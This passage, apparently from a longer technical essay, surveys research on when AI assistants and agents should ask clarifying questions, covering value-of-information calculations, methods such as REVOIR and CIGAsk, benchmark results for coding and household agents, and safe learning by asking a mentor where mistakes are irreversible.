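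The researchers also wrote "twins", facts that sound as important as the useful ones but leave the best plan unchanged. In a task with two vehicles, the time by which vehicle 1 must return affects the plan and the time for vehicle 2 does not. If language models asked about what mattered to the plan, they would learn far more useful facts than twins before submitting it. The difference was small:

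| Model | Useful facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% |

On 17 larger tasks, the difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task there and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the twins. A fourth model, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked almost no questions. Across all 43 tasks, 58 to 98% of the four models' first plans were impossible to carry out. This fell to 5 to 28% when the researchers supplied every fact at the start, so most of the failures came from missing information rather than poor planning.

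Information gain is still the right measure for one kind of decision. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues identify the decision problem that makes information gain valid, in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability the assistant gives to the person's true intention. That reward suits a forecaster, who has to report accurate probabilities, but an assistant clearing a desk only has to handle the papers well.

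The value of a question also depends on how many decisions its answer can help with. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) analyses how another decision that depends on the same facts adds to the value of information. If one answer settles what to do with three similar piles, it is worth 3 × 3.6 = 10.8 at p = 0.8, and asking still subtracts 3. An assistant that considers only the current pile will therefore ask too little at the start, when an answer could guide the most later decisions. It also may not know yet what those decisions will be. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) points out that the value of information does not directly cover questions asked with no particular decision in mind.

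### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues designed REVOIR to make this calculation for requests in ordinary language. One question in their tests was who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. The user might mean the 1947 film, with Edmund Gwenn, or the 1994 remake, with Richard Attenborough. For questions like this, REVOIR works as follows:

1. A language model writes five different guesses about what the user means. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the program turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
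2. The model drafts an answer and scores it under each guess. The weighted average, less any cost to the user of reading the answer, is the immediate value of acting.
3. The model drafts five clarifying questions. For each one, it plays a user who has each guess in mind, replies to the question, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and scores that. The average score, less the cost of the question and reply, is the value of asking.
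4. If the user can correct a wrong answer, REVOIR simulates the correction and the improved answer in the same way, and adds the expected gain to the value of acting.
5. It asks its best question if asking has the higher value, and otherwise gives its answer.

Suppose REVOIR gives the 1947 film a weight of 0.7 and the remake 0.3, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Answering "Gwenn" right away has an expected score of 0.7. Asking which film the user means always leads to a right answer. If the question and reply together take 0.1 off the score, REVOIR asks, because asking has an expected score of 0.9.

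Now suppose the user can correct a wrong answer, with a penalty of 0.05. REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus its largest weight, which here is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Answering immediately is then worth 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.985, so the question is no longer worth asking.

### Ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on factual questions that each had several possible meanings. A language model played the user and was given the intended meaning of each question. Another scored the final answers from 0 to 1. In one version of the test the assistant's first answer was final, and in the other the user could correct it up to five times.

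They compared REVOIR with a version that maximised information gain, and with one that kept asking until its entropy fell below a tuned threshold. They also tested ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions and has no explicit belief. These are some of the results with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. REVOIR and the information-gain version had a limit on how many words the user would read or write for free, and the table gives the smallest and largest limits:

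| Method | Questions (answer final) | Score | Questions (user can correct) | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest limit | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest limit | 5.57 | 0.553 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, smallest limit | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, largest limit | 9.06 | 0.536 | 8.53 | 1.67 | 0.556 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
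| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |

All the scores are close together. Answering without asking scored 0.495, and a model that rephrased the right answer after seeing it scored only 0.619. When human judges preferred one of two answers, they agreed with the scoring model in 41 of 57 cases, so small differences in score mean little. The methods differ more clearly in effort. With corrections available, ReAct scored about the same as REVOIR but needed a total of 5.1 questions and corrections, compared with 2.2 for REVOIR at its smallest limit.

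REVOIR was also the only method that generally needed less total help from users when they could correct it. At the largest limit, the total fell from 5.57 questions to 3.85 questions and corrections. At the smallest limit, it rose slightly, from 1.94 to 2.24. The entropy-threshold method did not factor in how easy a correction might be, and its total rose from 3.86 to 11.86.

More reasoning did not make the models better at deciding whether to ask. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini under ReAct above its low setting, the model asked for very few clarifications, and its scores improved little and unevenly. They found similar trends in other reasoning models. They suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to improve the answer rather than to check whether they had understood the question. An assistant that reasons more may therefore be more likely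 to go ahead on a wrong guess.

A model can sometimes avoid asking what a question means by answering several versions of it at once. When asked about Santa, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite named the actors from five versions of the story. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than every method that asked questions. However, the test favours this approach because the scoring did not penalise length or material the user didn't need. Similarly, an assistant can carry the mugs away before it knows what the desk is for, because doing so serves several possible goals. This approach fails when the possible goals require incompatible actions, such as shredding a pile of papers and keeping it.

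### Household tasks

The other test used a text simulation of a kitchen with more than 230 objects. The assistant had to make breakfast for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the percentage of those preferences that the finished breakfast satisfied. All the methods used Llama-3.1-70B:

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
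| Never asks | 28–29% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36–37% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask useful questions | 43–44% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always asks | 51–52% | 22 |
| REVOIR without example users | 50–52% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR with example users | 56–59% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Knows every preference | 66% | 0 |

Even with full knowledge of the preferences (bottom row), the model left a third of them unsatisfied, because it also had to carry out the cooking. REVOIR with example users came within 10 points of that result, satisfying 56 to 59% of preferences. It asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned policy, which satisfied about 44%.

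The 59% figure is somewhat generous, because the researchers tested REVOIR on users whose preferences were among the examples they had given it to help it guess. For other users, it reached 56%, which is better evidence of how it would do with a stranger.

Much of the gain also came from how REVOIR represented its guesses about the user. The best version kept a separate probability for each preference, such as avoiding dairy or liking toast, and could ask about one uncertain preference at a time. Another version kept a handful of complete user profiles instead. Without example users, it satisfied only 33 to 36% of preferences, no better than ReAct. A good rule for when to ask therefore helps little if the assistant's guesses about the user are poor.

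The test was harder for REVOIR in one way, because it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other methods could ask as they went along.

### When a correction costs less than a question

The assistant pays for a question every time it asks, but a correction costs something only when its guess was wrong. Let w be the probability that the best guess is right, c the cost of a question and its reply, k the cost of a correction, and h the harm done before the correction arrives. If a question or a correction would settle the matter completely, going ahead is better when

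(1 − w)(k + h) < c

In the Santa example, the left side is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, which is less than the 0.1 assigned to asking a question. A wrong answer does no harm if the user corrects it straight away. For shredding, h is 100 because the papers can't be recovered.

The assistant can sometimes reduce h by giving the person time to object. Suppose it puts the pile next to the shredder with a note saying it will shred the pile that evening, and having to object counts as a loss of 2 for the person. If they always see the note, this plan is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 at p = 0.8, compared with 5 for asking. If they miss 5% of such notes, the plan is worth 6.6, and if they miss more than about 13%, asking is better.

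Simulated users probably make corrections look more dependable than they are. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people read 89 conversations and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The readers agreed with the simulated user in 72 cases, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. Real users may therefore correct an assistant less often than the simulated users in REVOIR's tests do, though partly because they are easier to satisfy.

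Real people's corrections may also contain less information than simulated ones. Tang and colleagues recorded 19 people answering a planning assistant in 79 sessions. When the assistant proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would have fixed it. A standard simulated user left out the fact in only 7% of replies. "No, not that one" is enough when there are only two possible films, but it rules out only one of fifty ways to file the papers. The assistant needs some estimate of how much a correction will reveal about a person's preferences before it can count on being corrected.

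REVOIR coped with inattentive users. The researchers made one reply in five unhelpful, such as "just go with your best guess", without changing the user model inside REVOIR. When the first answer was final, REVOIR still scored highest of the methods compared on both Llama models. The researchers did not test confident but false replies, which would be more dangerous for an assistant about to do something irreversible.

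### Looking one question ahead

REVOIR estimates the value of each question as if the assistant will act immediately after the answer. This keeps the calculation manageable, but it can undervalue a question that is useful only when combined with another.

Suppose two people share the desk, each has a 0.9 probability of not needing the pile, and their needs are independent. The pile is junk only if neither needs it, so p = 0.81 and boxing is worth 4.48. Texting either person subtracts 1 from the payoff. If the assistant asks only one of them and hears that they don't need the pile, p rises to 0.9, and the assistant should still box it. The answer adds only 0.2, because the assistant leaves the pile alone if that person needs it. This is less than the 1 subtracted for the message, so an assistant that looks only one question ahead doesn't ask. But if it asks one person, and then the other when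 the first doesn't need the pile, it can safely shred the pile when neither needs it. That plan is worth 8.1 minus an average of 1.9 for the messages, or 6.2.

In Tang and colleagues' tasks, a missing fact can matter only once the assistant knows others. In the task with two vehicles, a 25-minute limit on each ride makes no difference to an assistant that knows only the records, but it changes the best plan once the assistant also knows the other missing facts.

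Planning a whole series of questions would avoid the problem, but *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) notes that the best plan is very difficult to compute, and its method also chooses one question at a time. In the kitchen test, REVOIR stopped after about two questions, even though the researchers had set the penalty for another at only 0.0005. It may have run out of useful questions or missed some that would have been useful only together.

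### Setting the cost of a question

The value of information tells the assistant when a question is worth its cost, but somebody has to supply the cost. On the desk, with the box available, a small change in it makes a large difference:

| Cost of asking | The assistant asks when p is between |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 and 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.20 and 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.50 and 0.97 |
| 4 | Never |

If a designer sets the penalty for asking at 4 when the person would set it at 2, the assistant will never ask about a pile. This mistake would be hard to notice from the assistant's behaviour, because boxing everything looks sensible.

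Existing systems use simple penalties for asking questions. In the tests with ambiguous questions, REVOIR applied no penalty to a message up to a set number of words, after which the penalty rose in proportion to the message's length. A short question therefore carried no penalty, even if it interrupted someone during a phone call. Dong and colleagues applied the same penalty to every question, although a tenth question is probably more annoying than a first. They describe measuring the real burden on people as an open research problem. That burden also depends on when the assistant asks and how it words the question, so a fixed penalty can't stay accurate for long.

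Errors in the estimated value of an answer matter most when the penalty for asking is high. In a version of the guessing game run with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Dong and colleagues' assistant beat the best tuned alternative by 5.01 to 3.65 when the penalty was 0.05 per question. At 0.10 it lost by 1.38 to 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an assistant that never asked scored 0. Its questions did not help enough to justify the penalty, probably because the model's probabilities were unreliable, especially for diseases. If a person dislikes interruptions, the assistant should ask only when the estimated value of the answer clearly exceeds the burden of asking, at least until it has compared its estimates with how much earlier answers helped.

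## When to ask and what to say

A question may be worth much less near the end of a job than at the start. Suppose the desk holds ten similar piles, either all junk or all wanted, with p = 0.8 for junk. A true answer improves on boxing by 3.6 a pile, so asking before touching any gains 36, less 3 for the interruption. Once the assistant has boxed five piles, the answer helps with only the other five and gains 18. After nine piles, it gains 3.6, which barely covers the interruption. The wording also matters, because a vague question may get a reply that doesn't show what the person wants.

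### How quickly an answer loses value

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, state the same idea as a general limit:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the work the assistant has already done based on a guess about the missing fact. In the desk example, C is 0.5 after five piles. Gulati and colleagues define C as a share of the actions taken so far, but by that definition, a first step based on a guess would make the answer worthless. The limit makes more sense if C is a share of the whole job.

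The limit also assumes that the assistant can't undo committed work. Suppose it can take out boxed piles that turn out to be junk and shred them, which raises the payoff for each from 6 to 10. If taking a pile out subtracts 1, the net gain is 3, and the answer is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 for each boxed pile. After five piles, the answer is worth 30 in total instead of 18, so asking late is much less wasteful when the work is reversible.

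Gulati and colleagues expected a missing goal to harm an agent's work early, because the choice of approach affects every later step. A missing input, such as which table holds the customer records, affects only the steps that use it, and an agent can sometimes find it by searching. They tested this on 84 tasks whose instructions lacked a fact, which they supplied partway through in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." They measured time as a percentage of the actions the same model took with full instructions. The agents could not ask questions, so the experiment measures the effect of timing separately from the ability to notice that something is missing.

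The experiment took more than 6,000 runs. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash worked on all three sets of tasks, which covered using software tools, office work in a simulated company, and code repair. DeepSeek V3.2 worked only on the tool tasks. The scores give the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Missing fact | From the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
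|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, tool tasks | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, code repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, code repair | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On the tool tasks, an agent that learned the goal 10% of the way through did almost as well as one that knew it from the start. An agent that learned it at 30% got only a quarter of the benefit. These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark came at the first or second action. In one task, the user wanted CSV data for a spreadsheet, but without further guidance the models produced JSON, a format meant for programs. When the request for CSV came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard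 three to five actions. When it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

The scores for inputs fall more slowly, and Gulati and colleagues conclude that an agent can wait until about halfway through a task to ask about them. The table only weakly supports that advice. On tool tasks, knowing the input from the start added 0.24 to the score, while an answer 30% or 50% of the way through added just 0.03. By the 30% mark, inputs had lost a larger share of their value than goals had.

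Late answers about constraints, goals and inputs helped agents in the paper's code-repair tests, although its summary says that any answer arriving after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer. An agent that learned of a constraint at the 90% mark scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 if it never did. One likely reason is that an agent can rewrite code until it submits it. Some of the code tasks were also so short that all five messages arrived at the first action, which hides part of any decline in the value of later answers.

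The clearest case of a late answer doing harm comes from the tool tasks, where agents scored 0.25 when they were told about the input late and 0.33 when they were never told. That gap is about two of the 28 pairs of model and task, so it could easily be chance. An agent can avoid harm by ignoring a late answer, so any real harm would come from clumsy repairs. In one office task, agents learned halfway through that a budget should be in thousands, and some made rounding errors when they rescaled figures they had already written. We can otherwise learn little about timing from the office tasks, because even fully informed agents succeeded at no more than 29% of them.

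In a separate test, three of the models could ask a simulated user for help in 100 sessions each. The prompt warned that the task might lack critical information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much, but every task had a fact missing, so the 52% rate doesn't show that. The average first question came too late to help much with a missing goal, though.

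### Looking around before asking

An assistant loses little by waiting if it spends the time reading. Looking through a pile of papers for names and dates doesn't commit it to a guess about what the person wants, but filing them does. The amount of work that depends on a guess therefore matters more than the number of steps taken, which only roughly indicates it.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that reading the code first also improves the questions. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code, then used about 4 questions per task to ask for what it could not find there. Qwen 3 Coder used about 6, many of which it asked immediately and about details it could have found in the code. The two models learned almost the same amount (0.171 and 0.179), measured by how much the replies added to the task description.

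Even a good first round of questions will miss something. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations between real clients and the freelancers they hired to write software. On average, 69% of the requirements that were missing from the first request but came out later appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came after that, so an assistant that asks only at the start should keep its work easy to change.

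### Generic and targeted questions

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives an example of how the wording of a question decides the result. A user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. One model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total of 131,028. A model trained with the paper's method, CIGAsk, asked which period the user meant, was told 2019, and gave the right figure of 73,260.

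CIGAsk trains a model with two rewards in addition to one for a correct final answer. The first measures how much the user's reply helps:

reward for a question = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without it)

A separate copy of the model, which does not change during training, computes both probabilities. If the reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. If the user only repeats the request, the probability stays about the same and the reward is close to zero. When the model being trained also did the scoring, the final answers were much worse, apparently because the scoring kept changing as the model learned.

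The second reward teaches the model when to ask. It adds 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 1,952 questions about financial tables, with GPT-4o as the user. The score measures how closely the words of the final answer match the right one:

| Method | Score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
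|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always asks first, from a fixed template | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| ReAct | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained on example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

Always asking from a template was worse than never asking. The two CIGAsk rewards also had different effects. Without the reward for useful replies, the model still asked for clarification on 76% of ambiguous requests, but its score after asking fell from 0.768 to 0.700. Without the reward for good timing, it asked for clarification on only 17% of them.

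CIGAsk still asks too often for a system that has to respect a person's time. Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so a model that asks for clarification on 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones asks about six in ten of its questions when the request was already clear.

Training a model to write questions that look good doesn't ensure that the questions help. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) added a small question-asking model, Qwen3-1.7B, to customer-service agents handling shop and airline requests. With no questions, the agents completed 15.4% of tasks. When the small model was trained on another language model's judgments of question quality, the agents asked 2.9 questions per task and completed 13.2%. When it was trained on how much each reply revealed about the user's goal, they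 asked 1.3 questions per task and completed 17.8%. The simulated user in training revealed facts only in reply to specific, relevant questions, so vague questions earned no reward.

The same distinction can determine whether the desk assistant should ask at all. At p = 0.8, a question about a single pile is worth the interruption only if at least 83% of replies settle the matter. "Can I shred these?" might get such a reply 95% of the time, but "What should I know about these papers?" might get one only 30% of the time. The assistant should ask the first question, but if it can think only of the second, it should box the pile.

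### Coding agents that can ask

Software tasks are a good way to test whether an assistant's questions help, because a program can check the finished work. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten 500 real reports of software faults, removing details such as error messages. Agents then worked from the full report, from the short one alone, or from the short one with a simulated user who had the missing details. When the researchers required agents to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. Llama tended to ask general questions, such as whether any workarounds existed.

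Questions can also be too specific. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about code details that the person reporting a fault would not know. The Claude Sonnet models asked more about what the software should do and how it failed, which a user can usually answer. But good questions were not enough to solve the problems. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 learned almost the same amount from their users, yet Sonnet solved 39.6% of the problems and Haiku solved 26.8%.

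When asking was optional, most models could not tell a complete report from a shortened one. With strong encouragement to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose whether to ask 89% of the time. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strongly the prompt encouraged it, and Llama 3.1 asked questions for 93% of the complete reports. Detecting missing information separately from writing code seems to help. A system in *Ask or Assume?* (2026) that does this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 69.4% of a similar set of incomplete problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent.

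Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, measured how efficiently agents ask. They started with 750 programming problems and made three versions of each, by removing the goal, removing a technical requirement, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. A scripted user answered the agents' questions. Each missing requirement that the agent recovered earned 1/log₂(turn + 1), which is 1 in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third. Some of the results for eleven agents were:

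| Agent | Requirements recovered | Average turn | Score adjusted for turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 95% | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93% | 1.9 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 64% | 1.6 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64% | 2.4 | 0.37 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 40% | 1.6 | 0.29 |

GPT5-Coder usually put several questions in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder asked one, waited, and only then identified the next one it needed. The score counts turns rather than questions, so it rewards grouping them, and an agent could earn full marks by asking twenty questions in its first message. The average turn can also mislead on its own because it leaves out requirements that an agent never recovered, which makes Aider look quick. Codex, which also used GPT-5, recovered 75% of the requirements, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model.

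Newer models ask more productively, but they still miss a lot. SWE-Clar consists of 100 tasks based on freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client for as long as it likes and then builds the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra passed every acceptance test on 67% of tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 60%. Two of the nine models also worked without questions and with the complete requirements:

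| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered somewhat more than half of the score these two models lost by starting with an incomplete request. The scores without questions are probably so low partly because the tests require specific inputs and outputs, which an agent often can't guess. The instructions also told agents to ask about such details, so the results are a better measure of how good their questions are than of whether they notice they need to ask.

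An agent can get the right reply and still misunderstand it. Li, Wang and colleagues quizzed each agent on the requirements after it had finished questioning the client. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement missing from the first request, 3% to 6% of the agent's answers were wrong. When an agent answered a question correctly, its software passed the matching tests 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 34% to 68% when it answered wrongly. An assistant could therefore catch some mistakes by restating the request in its own words before it starts.

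Choosing among possible questions also helps some recent models. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that collects many candidate questions and then discards those the agent doesn't need. The method chose questions more accurately than three other methods did when tested with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and a limit of five questions.

### Questions people can answer

Robotics researchers have also studied questions from the point of view of the person answering them. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) compared three kinds of question in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*. A label query asks whether an attempt is right ("Does this go in the drawer?"). A demonstration query asks the person to show the robot what to do. A feature query asks whether some aspect of the task matters ("Does the date on a letter affect where it goes?").

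Feature queries are useful because a demonstration may not show whether a feature matters to the person. If someone shows a robot how to carry coffee and pays no attention to how close the cup comes to a laptop, the robot can't tell whether they don't mind or didn't think of it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that names the feature it is unsure about before the person gives more demonstrations. In a small study with a physical robot, it estimated what people wanted more accurately when it explained its uncertainty this way than when it expressed it in other ways. The paper suggests that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters, which might make new demonstrations unnecessary.

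A robot can also show two movements and ask which is better. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a study of such comparisons in a coffee task, with and without a sentence naming the feature the robot was unsure about. The researchers simulated the movements because a real arm could not safely act out every option. A safety filter would have prevented accidents, but people would have seen only acceptable behaviour. An assistant working at a real desk has the same problem, so it should describe or draw a risky option instead of trying it.

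How hard a question is to answer depends on the kind of thinking it requires. *Task Matters* (2025), a study of how people question each other during household tasks, classifies questions partly by whether the answer takes recall, understanding, application or judgement. On that basis, "Where do you keep the stapler?" should be easier to answer than "Which of these two layouts do you prefer?"

It is harder to establish how many questions people will tolerate than which ones they can answer. *ProCompNav* (2026) describes an experiment in which people compared a long wait followed by several questions in a row with a short wait followed by questions at regular intervals. Each session had three yes/no questions, so the experiment compared the spacing of questions, not their number. It does address the assumption behind ClarEval's score that people prefer to get all the questions at once.

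### Proposals as questions

An assistant can also learn by proposing a change and seeing whether the person accepts it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model a person who may reject a good proposal because it takes too much effort to check:

P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρ g(d)])

ΔV is how much better the proposed state is for the person than the present one, and d is how much the two states differ. The function g(d) gives how hard a change of that size is to check, ρ is how much that effort deters this person, and κ is how consistently they respond. Finally, σ turns the result into a probability, which is one half when the value gained equals the penalty for checking.

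In Zhu and colleagues' numerical example, κ = 1, ρ = 0.5, g(d) = d² and ΔV = d. On the desk, d could be the number of drawers in a proposed reorganisation. Each drawer adds 1 to the value, but a larger plan quickly becomes harder to check:

| Drawers | Value gained | Penalty for checking | Chance of acceptance | Chance × value | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.62 | 0.24 |
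| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 0.55 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2% | 0.07 | 4.5 |

The last column is the Fisher information, κ² g(d)² P(1 − P), where P is the chance of acceptance. It measures how sharply the response distinguishes nearby values of ρ. The acceptance boundary is at a distance of 2, but the most informative proposal lies just beyond 3, where the person will probably refuse. One-drawer and four-drawer plans are less informative, because ρ has little effect on the response to the first and almost everyone rejects the second. Zhu and colleagues prove that the most informative distance always lies where rejection is more likely than acceptance, if the effort of checking eventually grows faster than the value.

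When a person rejects a plan, the reason could be how much checking they will tolerate or what they want done with the drawers, so the assistant has to keep a joint belief about both. Someone who rejects a three-drawer plan might accept the same changes one drawer at a time.

To use this, Zhu and colleagues built a planner that looks two proposals ahead and works out how each possible response would change its belief. In one simulation, a person wanted to reach one of four goals and large changes were hard to check. The planner succeeded in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for an assistant that also learned about the person but considered only the next proposal. When large changes were easy to check, the planner had no advantage. In a second simulation with two proposals, it succeeded in 81.5% of runs, compared with 55.5% for a planner that looked equally far ahead but ignored how the first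 response would change its belief.

The simulated people followed the same formula that the assistant used to predict them, so the results are little evidence of how well the formula describes real people. A rejected proposal used up only a turn in these simulations, but a real person spends time reading it and may read the next one less carefully. Even without that loss, proposing three drawers instead of two lowers the expected value by 0.45. The assistant should propose three only if a better estimate of ρ will improve later proposals by more than 0.45. If this is the last plan it will propose, it should propose two.

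## Getting help where a mistake cannot be undone

In the calculations so far, the desk assistant knew what each action would do. Suppose instead that the office has a new machine with two unmarked slots. One scans and files papers, the other shreds them, and the assistant has only a signed contract to test them with. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Heaven or Hell problem. One untried action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which.

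In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) explains why no learning rule alone can reliably avoid mistakes that cannot be undone. In one possible world, action a earns 1 at every step and action b leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In another, the effects are swapped. Before its first move, the agent cannot tell which world it is in. If it picks a with probability q, it gets trapped with probability 1 − q in the first world and q in the second, so in at least one of them it loses at least half the available reward on average. Knowing which world it is in would be valuable, but the agent can only find out by taking an action that may trap it.

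### Why most guarantees assume recovery

Most algorithms with proven limits on regret try everything and drop what works badly. This works only if the learner can recover from every mistake, so researchers usually assume that it can. Standard bandit problems limit how much one bad choice can lose. In other models, the learner returns to its starting point after each attempt, or can reach any state from any other.

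A less obvious way is to compare each decision only with the best one still available. An agent already in Hell then has no further regret, because every action there is equally bad. Kosoy notes that learners with this kind of guarantee across a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

These assumptions suit website layouts and simulated games. Even conservative exploration, which keeps an agent close to a baseline, needs a limit on how much the agent can lose in one trial. Without such a limit, the agent needs knowledge that doesn't come from its own trials. Kosoy observes that people already have this knowledge for any task a person can do, but that much of it is hard to write down. The agent can instead ask a mentor whose choices are safe to copy.

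### The chance of never failing

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent whose only goal is to avoid irreparable harm. At each step t, it sees a situation xₜ and either picks an action yₜ or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs:

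chance of no catastrophe = μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

The chance of avoiding catastrophe over a whole run is the product of the chances at each step, so small risks compound in a way that an average would hide. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe. It needs to be 99.999% safe at each step for a 99% chance. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret, meaning the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, to approach zero as runs get longer. The agent never sees the payoffs, because people can observe whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

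They prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking the mentor at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would never cause one. The proof divides the possible situations, represented by numbers from 0 to 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky. The mentor's answer in one section gives no information about any other.

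In a run of a million steps divided into 10,000 sections, an agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections without one. It has to guess in those sections, and picks the risky action about half the time, or about 450,000 times in total. If the risk grows as fast as the proof allows, the action has an average risk of only 0.000025 each time, but taking it that often leaves the agent a chance of about 1 in 77,000 of getting through the whole run. A long enough run can be divided finely enough to produce the same result, however slowly the share of questions falls.

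The proof relies on a mentor whose choices follow no simple pattern. If the mentor's rule comes from a known family that is simple enough to learn, both the rate of asking and the total regret can fall to zero. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the family contains a rule for every possible combination of answers. Suppose the mentor keeps papers dated after some cutoff and shreds the rest. Either answer is possible for a single paper, but no cutoff keeps an older paper and shreds a newer one. The VC dimension is therefore 1, and an answer about one paper can determine the answers for many others. In the proof, the VC dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

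A finite VC dimension is enough for the guarantee only if new situations are somewhat random. An opponent who chose every paper could keep picking dates in the range where the agent was still unsure of the cutoff. The guarantee would then require a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that even simple cutoff rules don't meet.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

The 2025 paper adds ordinary rewards in a world that never resets and where actions can have permanent effects. Plaut and colleagues run the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards. If the agent goes to Hell and the mentor to Heaven, the agent's regret grows at every later step.

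At each step, their agent does the following:

1. A learner trained on the mentor's earlier answers proposes an action.
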